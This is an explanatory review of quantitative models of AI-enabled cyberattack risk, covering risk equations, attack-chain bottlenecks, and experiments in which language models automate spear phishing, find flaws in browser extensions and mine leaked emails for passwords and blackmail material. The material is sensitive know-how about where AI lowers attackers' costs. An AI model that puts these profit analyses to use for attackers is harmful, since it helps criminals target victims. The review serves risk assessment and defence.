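# Quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattack risk, 2024 to 2026

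## What a quantitative cyber risk model contains

A quantitative cyber risk model estimates how much harm a given type of cyberattack does, usually in dollars per year. Since 2024, a few research groups and one AI developer have published models that estimate how this harm changes when attackers have access to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at the time. Such a system might help a fraudster write persuasive emails, help a criminal gang find a flaw in a company's software, or let either of them run many more attacks at once. Researchers build these models by breaking an attack into parts, estimating a number for each part without AI, estimating how AI changes each number, and combining the adjusted numbers.

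### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

AI developers already test their systems for hacking skill, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the share that the system completes. Companies use the results in "if-then" frameworks, under which they add safeguards or restrict a system's release if it reaches a certain level of capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, has compiled its members' levels. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity, for instance, covers a model that can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets".

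*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. Two systems with the same score pose different risks if anyone can download the first but only a few vetted security firms can use the second. A score also doesn't measure how many criminals would attempt attacks, whom they would target or what a victim would lose.

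*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research group SaferAI, argues that if nobody measures the risk, nobody can work out how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the safeguard is enough. The companion method paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), cites the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, a number engineers can compare with their estimates. By contrast, AI companies' thresholds mostly rely on words such as "significant" or "meaningful" help to attackers, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgement about what those words cover.

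The Forum grants that risk thresholds measure the right thing, but it prefers capability thresholds because future risk is so complex and uncertain that companies would struggle to apply risk thresholds reliably. European policy has nonetheless moved towards modelling. Touzet and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks, which include cyber offence.

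### The risk equation

SaferAI's models rest on one multiplication, and most of the other published models estimate some piece of it:

**Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success**

"Expected" here refers to the average yearly loss that the model assigns to one type of attack, not a forecast for any particular year. The general form of the equation has only three terms: how often something starts, how likely it is to run to completion, and how much harm follows. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split the first term in two because AI could raise it in two ways, by tempting new people into crime and by speeding up those already in it.

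In an invented example of the equation, a hundred gangs each try ten attacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. All the gangs then get an AI system that helps a little with everything.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
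| Damage per success | $50,000 | $60,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected annual damage | $1.0 million | $3.5 million | 3.5 |

The damage rises three and a half times, even though no factor rises by more than half. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have estimated a 50% increase. Errors multiply in the same way, so a modeller who guesses each of the four factors 50% too high gets an answer about five times too large.

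The "without AI" column is the baseline, the estimated risk when attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to help them. Uplift is the change from the baseline when attackers have a given AI system. It can apply to any row of the table, so "uplift in attempts" and "uplift in damage" are different quantities. A modeller can state uplift as a ratio or a difference. Here the uplift in expected annual damage is 3.5-fold, or $2.5 million.

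Baselines are hard to estimate, even though they describe a world that has already happened. Murray and colleagues assemble theirs from police, government and industry figures, mostly from before attackers used AI widely, and have a specialist review each one. Even the worldwide total for cybercrime damage is in dispute. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), surveys 27 estimates and first defines what counts as damage. It includes money stolen or extorted, the cost of cleaning up and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and lost reputation because they are so hard to measure.

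Modellers also use different baselines. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) modelled self-spreading malware and asked experts to assume "no further improvements in AI". That baseline includes whatever help the AI of 2025 already gave, so an uplift measured from it is not directly comparable with one measured from a world without useful AI.

### Attackers and attack chains

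The equation is meaningful only for one kind of attacker carrying out one kind of attack, because an average across attackers as different as a teenage hacker and an intelligence agency would describe neither. SaferAI sorts attackers using a scale of operational capacity that RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed in 2024 for a report on protecting AI systems from theft.

The scale runs from OC1 to OC5, and each level includes the capacities of all those below it. OC1 covers amateur attempts, including untargeted attacks sent out widely in the hope that someone falls for them. OC2 covers professional but opportunistic work of moderate effort. OC3 covers organised cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SaferAI uses OC4 for sabotage of critical infrastructure. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

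RAND graded operations rather than actors because the same state can run both careless and superb operations. Murray and colleagues apply the scale to actors, so that an OC3 actor is one that would perform at most OC3-level operations. RAND presents the levels as thresholds along a continuum and warns that OC3 in particular covers very different attackers, so a single success probability for OC3 is an average across them.

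The probability of success needs to be broken down along the attack chain, the sequence of stages an attacker must complete, from finding a target to causing harm. The standard vocabulary for these stages comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that divides attacks into tactics (the attacker's goals) and techniques (the ways of reaching them). SaferAI used the 14 tactics then in the catalogue. Two of them are preparation: studying the target (reconnaissance) and acquiring tools and infrastructure (resource development). Initial access is the first foothold in the victim's systems, and execution is running malicious code there. Once inside, attackers may try to keep their foothold (persistence), gain higher permissions (privilege escalation), avoid detection (defense evasion), steal passwords (credential access), learn how the network is laid out (discovery) and spread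 to other machines (lateral movement). The remaining four tactics are gathering the data they want (collection), directing the compromised machines from outside (command and control), copying data out (exfiltration) and causing disruption or destruction (impact). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) record that the April 2026 version of the catalogue split defense evasion into two tactics, stealth and defense impairment.

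A real attack may skip some tactics, repeat others or take them out of order. A model only needs to include the tactics that the attack cannot do without. If all of these must succeed, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, each calculated assuming the attacker has completed the earlier stages.

If four stages of a five-stage attack each succeed 90% of the time and the other succeeds 5% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3.3% of the time. An AI system that made the four easy stages certain to succeed would raise that only to 5%. If it instead raised the hard stage from 5% to 20%, the whole attack would succeed about 13% of the time. The hard stage is the bottleneck, the stage whose difficulty (or cost, in some models) most limits how many attacks happen. An AI system can therefore score well on many hacking tasks but change the risk very little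 if none of those tasks resembles the bottleneck.

### Bayesian networks, expert estimates and random draws

Multiplying single numbers hides how the numbers depend on each other and how uncertain they are. Bayesian networks represent the dependence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, each with a probability distribution, in which arrows show which quantities depend on which.

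A small Bayesian network has three nodes in a row: AI capability → break-in → damage. Suppose the attackers' AI has a 40% chance of being strong and a 60% chance of being weak. A break-in succeeds 10% of the time with weak AI and 20% with strong AI. Half of all break-ins lead to damage, and there is no damage without a break-in. The chance of a break-in is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 14%, and the chance of damage is 7%. If testers establish that the AI is strong, the modeller sets the first node to "strong" and the chance of damage rises to 10%. In SaferAI's networks the first node is a benchmark score, so test results can update the risk estimate. The calculation also works in reverse. If damage has occurred, the chance that the AI was strong rises from 40% to 57%.

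The diagram has no arrow directly from AI capability to damage, which amounts to assuming that strong AI helps attackers get in but does not help them once they are inside. If that is wrong, the network needs another arrow, and someone has to supply more numbers for it.

Modellers take some of the numbers from past incidents. For the rest, they use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting estimates from specialists when there is little data. In the protocol that SaferAI follows, each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their level of confidence in that range. The experts then discuss their answers with each other and revise them.

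The models use Monte Carlo simulation to handle these ranges. The computer draws a random value from each distribution, for the number of attackers, the attempts, the success rate and the damage, then multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results is the expected annual damage, and their spread shows how widely the plausible answers vary.

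The average result can be far from the typical one, and often is in estimates of rare, expensive attacks. In the earlier example of a hundred gangs, suppose everything stays at baseline except the number of gangs, which has a 90% chance of being 100 and a 10% chance of being 2,000. The median result is still $1 million a year, but the average rises to $2.9 million because of the 10% chance of 2,000 gangs.

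Each random draw also has to preserve correlations between factors. Suppose a model gives even odds to 100 gangs with a 2% success rate and 200 gangs with a 4% success rate, with each gang making ten attempts a year. The true average is 50 successful attacks a year, but multiplying the average number of gangs by the ten attempts and the average success rate gives 45. In each draw, SaferAI's simulations take every factor from the same expert, so an expert's belief that AI is very useful is reflected in all the factors. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model the link between success and recruitment, although better odds would probably attract more attackers.

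The spread of results in such a simulation represents the experts' uncertainty about the factors, but not the random variation that makes some years worse than others.

### An earlier decomposition without the numbers

Breaking cyber risk into attackers, targets and stages predates dollar estimates. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) did much of this qualitatively. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The paper's template uses an inability argument, which is that the AI system cannot give attackers dangerous help, even with every safeguard removed.

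The template starts from the claim that there is no unacceptable cyber risk and splits it into smaller claims. It relies on monitoring after release for novel kinds of attack, which nobody can list in advance. It divides known kinds into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person without technical expertise uses AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Developers then choose test tasks that stand in for the real activity and check whether the AI raises that person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier. They begin with the easiest attacks because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. At each step, the template also lists "defeaters", ways the argument could fail, such as evaluators choosing tasks on which the system happens to do badly.

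Goemans and colleagues considered a numerical risk threshold but rejected it, writing that nobody could evaluate one reliably and that tying test results to one would imply a rigour that did not exist. They also noted that their template treated claims as simply true or false, and that it covered attackers' skill but not whether AI would increase the scale of attacks or their frequency, which is half of the risk equation.

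A year later, SaferAI answered that rough numbers are still better than adjectives because they expose disagreement and can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly harm figures don't move, the model needs a review. This is a fair test for a tenfold error but a poor one for a 30% error, because researchers cannot agree on the size of existing losses. The cyber report also advises against using its exact figures for decisions yet, which concedes much of the 2024 objection.

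### The published models

The models differ in how much of the equation they calculate. Studies of phishing and extortion compare an attacker's takings with the costs. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose 2025 analysis Murray and colleagues summarise, examine which attack stages require the most resources and how far AI reduces those requirements. SaferAI ran a small pilot before its nine full models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) applies a Bayesian network to phishing. The GovAI worm model continues the calculation to a dollar figure.

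| Who | When | Scenario | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit studies | From 2024 | Phishing and extortion | Attacker's profit with and without AI |
| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Representative attack chains | Costliest stages, and how much AI reduces their cost |
| SaferAI pilot | 2025 | One factor in a cyberattack model | Link from a benchmark score to that factor |
| Murray and colleagues, SaferAI | December 2025 | Nine attacks, from OC1 phishing to OC5 espionage | Expected annual damage at baseline and at two levels of AI |
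| Jackson and colleagues, UC Berkeley | January 2026 | AI-assisted phishing | Bayesian network to inform risk thresholds |
| Halstead and Righetti, GovAI | July 2026 | Worms that destroy or encrypt data | Added expected damage of roughly $1–10 billion a year, if AI reaches a specified capability |

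## Attack profit with and without AI: phishing and extortion

The simplest published models ask when an attack pays. For a criminal after money, an attack is worthwhile when

**probability of success × gain > cost per target**

The cost includes the attacker's time, valued at what they could earn doing something else. Many attacks also have a setup cost, such as for building a tool or finding a software flaw, which the attacker pays once regardless of the number of targets. The combined profits from all targets have to cover this setup cost.

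### How a lower cost raises the number of attacks

In a hypothetical example, a fraudster can reach a million people and succeeds with 1% of those they target. A few of the million would lose a lot of money and most would lose very little, and the fraudster can tell them apart. Each attempt costs $20 by hand and $0.50 with an AI system, which does not make the fraud more convincing.

| Gain from a success | People | Expected gain per attempt | Worth $20? | Worth $0.50? |
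|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1,000 | $50 | Yes | Yes |
| $200 | 100,000 | $2 | No | Yes |
| $20 | 899,000 | $0.20 | No | No |

The fraudster's attempts rise from 1,000 to 101,000 and successes from 10 to 1,010, with no increase in skill. The total stolen rises only fivefold, from $50,000 to $250,000, because the new victims have less money to steal. A modeller who raised the number of attempts but kept the old damage per success would overestimate the new total by a factor of about 20.

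### A phishing experiment from 2024

Phishing emails try to get people to click a link or hand over a password. Spear phishing tailors the email to its recipient, which traditionally takes time. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about a person, compiled a profile, then wrote and sent a personalized email. They mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time.

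Researchers recruited 101 people in and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. A generic scam email got clicks from 12% of its recipients. Emails written by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and AI emails that a person checked and sometimes edited got 56%. The automated emails cost about four cents each. Doing the same profiling and writing by hand for four targets took the researchers about 34 minutes per target.

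Each group had only about 25 people, so the matching 54% figures are weak evidence that AI equals human experts. The automated group's result is consistent with a true click rate from roughly 35% to 70%. Participants had also told the researchers their affiliation and field of work, which helped the tool find the right person.

### The profit calculation

To estimate profit, Heiding and colleagues split the probability of a successful phish into the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to money. Their experiment measured only the chance of a click. They found no credible estimates of how often clicks lead to money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6% (low), 2.35% (medium) and 7.9% (high). They took the gain per successful phish, $136, from an industry estimate.

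Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the peer-reviewed version, kept the 2024 click data but changed the wage they assumed for attackers outside the United States. They had used a Russian average of $5.47 an hour and now used a global average of $2.25. Their revised estimates of profit per hour, after subtracting the wage the attacker gives up, are:

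| Wage and conversion rate | Generic email | Human expert | Fully automated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wage, low | −$34.2 | −$33.7 | −$11.2 |
| US wage, medium | −$33.1 | −$31.1 | $65.7 |
| US wage, high | −$29.6 | −$22.9 | $309.6 |
| Global wage, low | −$1.9 | −$1.4 | $21.1 |
| Global wage, medium | −$0.8 | $1.2 | $98.0 |
| Global wage, high | $2.7 | $9.4 | $341.9 |

In the US case with medium conversion, the attacker spends one minute on each automated email and so sends 60 an hour. These bring in 60 × 53.8% × 2.35% × $136, or about $103. Subtracting $3 for AI fees and web domains and $34.55 for the wage leaves a profit of about $66. The human expert spends half an hour on each email and takes in about $3.50 an hour. The two kinds of email earn almost the same amount per recipient, so the difference in profit comes almost entirely from the time spent on each email.

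The attacker also has to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues price at $16,120, based on 260 hours of an engineer's time. At the global wage and medium conversion, the attacker makes about $1.63 per email and so breaks even after 9,878 targets. Breaking even takes 2,832 targets with high conversion and 45,860 with low conversion.

The profit calculation overstates the human experts' time. It counts half an hour of work for every recipient, although the experts wrote one email and sent it to all 25 people in their group. Spreading the half hour over 25 people gives 1.2 minutes each, close to the minute counted for AI, and turns the experts' hourly loss of $31 in the US case into a profit of about $52. Heiding and colleagues note that a shared email works only for a small group of similar people and would probably do badly with a larger, more varied one. That is a fair defence, but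 it narrows the finding to attacks in which every email has to be different, where AI saves a great deal of time. The calculation also counts 15 minutes per recipient for generic phishing, although a criminal can send the same message to thousands of people.

The study's headline claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is also unstable because the human expert's profit is close to zero, so small changes in the assumptions change the ratio greatly. At the global wage, the revised table gives a ratio of about 80 with medium conversion and 36 with high conversion. At the US wage, the ratio is not meaningful because the expert loses money.

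### What later experiments found

A much larger experiment found lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to 7,741 employees of a university. Their system, which ran AI models on the researchers' own hardware, needed only an email address to search the web and write a tailored message.

| Email | Recipients | Click rate |
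|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a human | 2,166 | 4.1% |

Emails personalised by AI had more than twice the click rate of generic emails, but the human's emails did far better than the AI's. Everyone who received a personalised email had public information online, whereas most recipients of generic emails did not. Among the minority of generic-email recipients who had public profiles, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the subgroup. Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation may therefore come from differences between the recipients.

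The university probably lowered the click rates by telling staff that a phishing exercise was coming, but it raised them by setting its spam filter to let the emails through. Czybik and colleagues regard their attack as a conservative lower bound because they used freely available models and did little to optimise them.

Other evidence suggests that 54% is not a general click rate for AI phishing. Carrier Management (2025) reported that about 11% of 108 older Americans clicked on AI-written emails in a test Heiding ran with Reuters. Click rates vary widely even without AI. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing experiments, describes one with 7,225 students in which the average click rate was 13.3%, but an email with a threat about course registration had a rate of 37.3%.

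With the 10% click rate and everything else in Heiding and colleagues' calculation unchanged, AI phishing is much less profitable. At medium conversion, an email brings in about 32 cents. An attacker on the global wage would need around 69,000 targets to pay for the tool, seven times as many as in the original calculation. At low conversion, they would never recover the cost. An attacker on the US wage would lose money even at medium conversion, because a minute of their time costs 58 cents.

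AI emails still earn more per hour than human-written ones in this version. The human in the 2026 experiment got 2.4 times as many clicks as the AI but took seven minutes per email. On the same assumptions, that brings in about $6.60 an hour before costs, compared with $19 for AI emails that take a minute each. Czybik and colleagues put the full cost of their AI emails at under three cents each, and their system needed no human time. The two experiments gave different results on how persuasive AI is, but in both, AI made tailored emails very cheap.

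### Small targets and tailored extortion

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to software flaws and extortion. It defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it. Because that cost is large and fixed, criminals look for flaws in products with millions of users. They also treat all victims alike, since studying each one would take too long. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, suits this approach because almost everyone wants their files back.

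AI could change both habits. If it makes flaws cheap to find, software with only a few hundred users becomes worth attacking. If it also makes victims' files cheap to read, an extortionist can look for whatever each victim would pay most to keep private. Carlini and colleagues add that criminals can tolerate unreliable AI, since they lose about a tenth of the value if a tenth of their attempts fail because the AI made something up.

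Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on obscure software by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, of which three were severe. Using the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw. For comparison, companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for reports of a similar type of flaw. The researchers concluded that attacking the small extensions was very unlikely to be profitable.

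That conclusion does not follow directly from their equation. An attacker could recover $90 by making nine cents from each of 1,000 users. But the $270 leaves out the costs of having people check 54 reports, carrying out an attack, and collecting the money. Whether the attack is profitable depends mostly on these missing costs.

For extortion, the researchers used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Searching all the emails for passwords and similar secrets cost $1.50 with a conventional scanning tool and $60 to $100 with language models. One language model found over 600 passwords and raised fewer false alarms than the conventional tool, which found slightly more than 300. The researchers estimate that the extra expense is worthwhile if a password is worth more than 40 cents.

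Finding material for blackmail cost more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair. Running it on the whole email collection would cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee, and most employees might have nothing worth paying to hide. These figures also exclude the cost of breaking in.

Carlini and colleagues judged in May 2025 that their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but they expected that to change soon. GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price. If nothing else changes, falling AI prices will eventually make any attack whose main cost is AI profitable, but they reduce the total cost much less when most of it is human work.

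### Defenders, rivals and the cost of collecting the money

Both sets of calculations assume that nothing else changes. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that large profits may last only until people and companies adapt. In their tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, and screening a thousand emails with AI costs $3 to $9. If a filter stopped that share of an attacker's emails, expected revenue at medium conversion would fall from $1.72 per email to about 5 cents. Each email costs the attacker about 9 cents even at the global wage, so the campaign would lose money.

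Real filters may do worse, since attackers can rewrite their emails until they get through. The AI flagged none of the test's 18 legitimate emails, but that sample is too small to show how much legitimate mail such a filter would block. Defenders can also limit the harm after a click. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the 2026 experiment's researchers work, recommends stricter containment measures because it assumes personalised phishing will compromise some accounts.

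Competition among attackers would also reduce profits. If AI makes phishing attractive, more people will try it, often on the same victims, who have limited money to lose and may become more suspicious with every attempt. Profit per attacker could then fall while total damage rises. A model of a single attacker's profit can't capture this competition or show how many people would take up the crime. It also leaves out spies and saboteurs, whose gains are hard to measure in dollars.

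The most important gap is between a click and a theft. A person who clicks may not enter a password, the password may not open anything valuable, and the bank may stop the transfer. The borrowed conversion rates have to account for all of these possibilities, and the high rate is 13 times the low one. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time an attacker needs to turn a click into money. In their US case with medium conversion, an hour of automated phishing produces about 32 clicks but only 0.76 paying victims. If collecting from each paying victim took an hour of work, profit would fall from $66 an hour to about $22. Making the emails even cheaper would barely help this attacker, because most of the remaining cost would come from later stages of the attack chain. Google DeepMind's analysis covers costs across all of those stages.

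## Google DeepMind's analysis of which attack stages cost the most

A modeller needs to know the cost of each stage of the attack chain to find where AI would save an attacker the most. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked security experts at Google to estimate these costs for 13 well-known attacks. They also tested whether Gemini, Google's AI model, had the skills that the expensive stages require.

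The Google DeepMind researchers argue that the main danger is cost collapse, a sharp fall in the cost of an attack stage because AI can do most of the work. For example, finding an unknown software flaw can take experts months. This expense has helped limit complex attacks to well-funded groups, but it would no longer do so if AI could find flaws quickly and cheaply.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare their method to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a basket of typical purchases, and researchers could track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves. They would choose the attacks, find the stages that cost attackers the most, build tests of the skills those stages require, and use an AI model's results to estimate how much the model would save an attacker.

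### Choosing the attacks

The researchers started with over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. The attempts involved more than 20 countries. The researchers sorted examples by the stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a standard description of attacks from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The chain has seven stages, compared with the 14 MITRE tactics that SaferAI used.

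| Stage | What the attacker does | Example of recorded AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | Looking up an organisation's staff |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious tools | Getting help with malicious scripts |
| Delivery and exploitation | Gets the tools to the victim and uses a weakness to break in | Making fraudulent business emails more persuasive |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Installing an email plug-in unnoticed |
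| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | Writing code to read a machine's logs remotely |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | Finding sensitive documents in a large collection |

Many of the examples are requests for information or routine coding help. They show what attackers wanted from AI but not how much it helped them, and the 12,000 figure counts attempts to use AI, not attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the underlying data as Gemini activity by known hacking groups, so it is a poor guide to groups that Google has not identified or that use other companies' AI.

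To choose the basket, the researchers combined these records with a database of major cyber incidents and with reports from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They settled on seven types. Besides phishing and malware (malicious software such as ransomware and worms), these were:

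- **Denial of service:** overwhelming a website or service so that nobody can use it.
- **Man-in-the-middle:** secretly intercepting communications between two parties.
- **SQL injection:** getting a website to pass harmful commands to its database.
- **Zero-day attack:** exploiting a flaw that defenders do not yet know about.
- **Cross-site scripting:** planting malicious code in web pages that other people visit.

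SaferAI later reused these categories when it chose its scenarios. The categories overlap because some describe how attackers get in and others describe the tool they use. For example, the paper lists a 2024 ransomware attack on LoanDepot, an American mortgage lender, under phishing. The overlap matters little for deciding which skills to test, but adding up the risk from all seven types would count some attacks twice. The seven types also can't be used to estimate how much AI helps with cybercrime in general, because the researchers deliberately picked attacks that AI seemed likely to help with.

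### What ten experts thought the attacks would cost

The researchers first used Mandiant's records to list the likely bottlenecks for different types of attack. For zero-day attacks, these included finding the flaw, turning it into a reliable exploit, and using the exploit before anyone fixed the flaw. The list did not show how much each bottleneck cost, so the researchers ran a survey, described in the paper's Appendix A.

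Google DeepMind recruited ten offensive security experts from Google and selected 13 attacks from 2010 or later. Each attack had caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or a serious loss of state secrets.

| Kind of attack | Cases |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Stuxnet (2010), Ukraine's power grid (2015) |
| Destruction or ransomware | WannaCry (2017), NotPetya (2017), Ireland's health service (2021) |
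| State espionage | Duqu 2.0 (2015), the US Office of Personnel Management (2015), SolarWinds (2020), Storm-0558's intrusion at Microsoft (2023) |
| Large data breaches | Target (2013), Anthem (2015), Equifax (2017), Marriott (2018) |

Each expert reviewed two attacks. For every stage, they read a detailed description of what the attackers had done and achieved. They estimated how many days a typical cyber expert at Google would need to reproduce the stage without AI, and how much that person would spend on things such as hardware. The experts gave ranges and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the estimates.

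Seven of the attacks had two reviewers, who read each other's estimates and could revise their own. The other six had one reviewer, who received anonymous feedback from a second expert.

The researchers converted the days of work into dollars using a salary of $500,000, or about $2,000 per working day. They then calculated each stage's share of the attack's total cost and called a stage a bottleneck if its share was at least 10%.

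| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

Weaponization was the most common bottleneck and accounted for over a third of the average attack's cost. Costs were spread more evenly across stages in the large data breaches.

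The paper is unclear about which attacks the averages cover. It says at one point that they cover only attacks in which the stage was a bottleneck. That cannot be true of the average shares, because a bottleneck has a share of at least 10% by definition and four of the seven are lower. The seven shares add up to about 100%, which suggests that they are averages across all 13 attacks.

Actions on objectives has by far the highest average cost because of one attack, SolarWinds, in which spies reached their victims through a tampered software update. Without SolarWinds, the stage's average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500 and its share falls to 11%. If the averages cover all 13 attacks, the experts' estimates for this stage of SolarWinds came to about $6.6 million, or 97% of the cost of the whole operation. Shares are a better basis for ranking the stages because every attack counts equally,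 however expensive it was.

The 10% cutoff is so low that if all seven stages of an attack cost the same, each would have a 14% share and count as a bottleneck. The experts' estimates produced 34 bottlenecks in 13 attacks, or 2.6 per attack. A bottleneck in this study is therefore any stage with a substantial cost, not just the most limiting one.

### Why the most expensive stage matters

Suppose an attack has five stages that take 2, 5, 40, 20 and 5 person-days, a total of 72. One AI system can do the three shortest stages by itself. Another can do nine-tenths of the longest stage and nothing else.

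| Stage | Days without AI | Days if AI does the three cheapest stages | Days if AI does 90% of the costliest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| E | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 72 | 60 | 36 |

If AI did all the work in the three stages that need the least labour, each attack would take 12 fewer days of labour, or 17% less. Cutting the 40-day stage to four days would save 36 days, or 50%. A team with 720 days of labour a year could carry out ten attacks without AI, 12 if AI did the three shortest stages, and 20 if it cut the 40-day stage to four days.

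The saving equals a stage's share of the total cost multiplied by the fraction of that stage's cost that AI removes. Stage C makes up 56% of the cost and AI removes 90% of it, so the saving is 50%. With the average shares from Google's survey, a 90% cut in the cost of weaponization would save about 32% of the cost of an attack, more than the roughly 28% saved by making exploitation, delivery, command and control, and installation all free.

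Once stage C takes only four days, stage D becomes the main obstacle, at 20 of the remaining 36 days. Stages B and E still take five days each, but they now also count as bottlenecks under the 10% rule because the total has shrunk. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the analysis as AI improves, which Rodriguez and colleagues say they intend to do.

### Fifty challenges for Gemini

Ideally, a test of a costly stage would measure how much time AI saves compared with a person working without it, how often the AI succeeds, how much skill its user needs, and how easily an attacker could repeat the task on many targets. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to combine such measurements into a "cost differential score" for each AI model.

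Google DeepMind used simpler tests, a set of 50 hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests for AI. The challenges were not public, which reduced the risk that the answers were in Gemini's training data. Some involved finding and exploiting a flaw in a single machine or service, others required avoiding detection, and the most elaborate simulated an attack on a network. In each challenge, the AI had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, using up to 30 commands.

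The researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (a check that the AI can follow instructions) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 4 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 1 |

Gemini succeeded on 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden), 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in vulnerability exploitation. If each challenge belongs to exactly one of these groups, the only counts that fit the overall result are 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16. One more success in exploitation would have doubled that group's rate, so these figures allow only a rough comparison between skills.

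Most failures came from simple command errors or poor strategy. Gemini often tried generic approaches or got stuck repeating small variations of one that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that Gemini could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that the AI of the time mainly helped them work faster and on a larger scale.

The researchers also concluded that AI had significant potential to help attackers avoid detection and keep their access, skills that other tests often neglected. But they linked these skills mainly to installation and to command and control, the two stages that took the least effort in their own survey. Eliminating all the work in both stages would save less than 10% of the effort in an average attack. Better evasion could still be very valuable to an attacker because it makes success more likely, a benefit that an estimate in person-days doesn't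 capture.

A success rate also does not measure how much AI reduces the cost of an attack. An AI that solves 30% of malware challenges does not necessarily remove 30% of the cost of writing malware, since the unsolved challenges may represent most of the work. The rate also omits the time a person would spend checking and repairing the AI's output. The paper presents potential savings in a colour-coded chart of attack types and stages, but the numbers it reports for Gemini are success rates. It gives no formula connecting the experts' cost estimates to the test results.

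### Relative cost as a proxy for risk

The framework estimates none of the four factors in the risk equation, from the number of attackers to the damage per successful attack. Its dollar figures measure attackers' costs, not victims' losses. If AI halved the cost of both a phishing campaign and an attack on a power grid, the framework would show the same relative saving for each.

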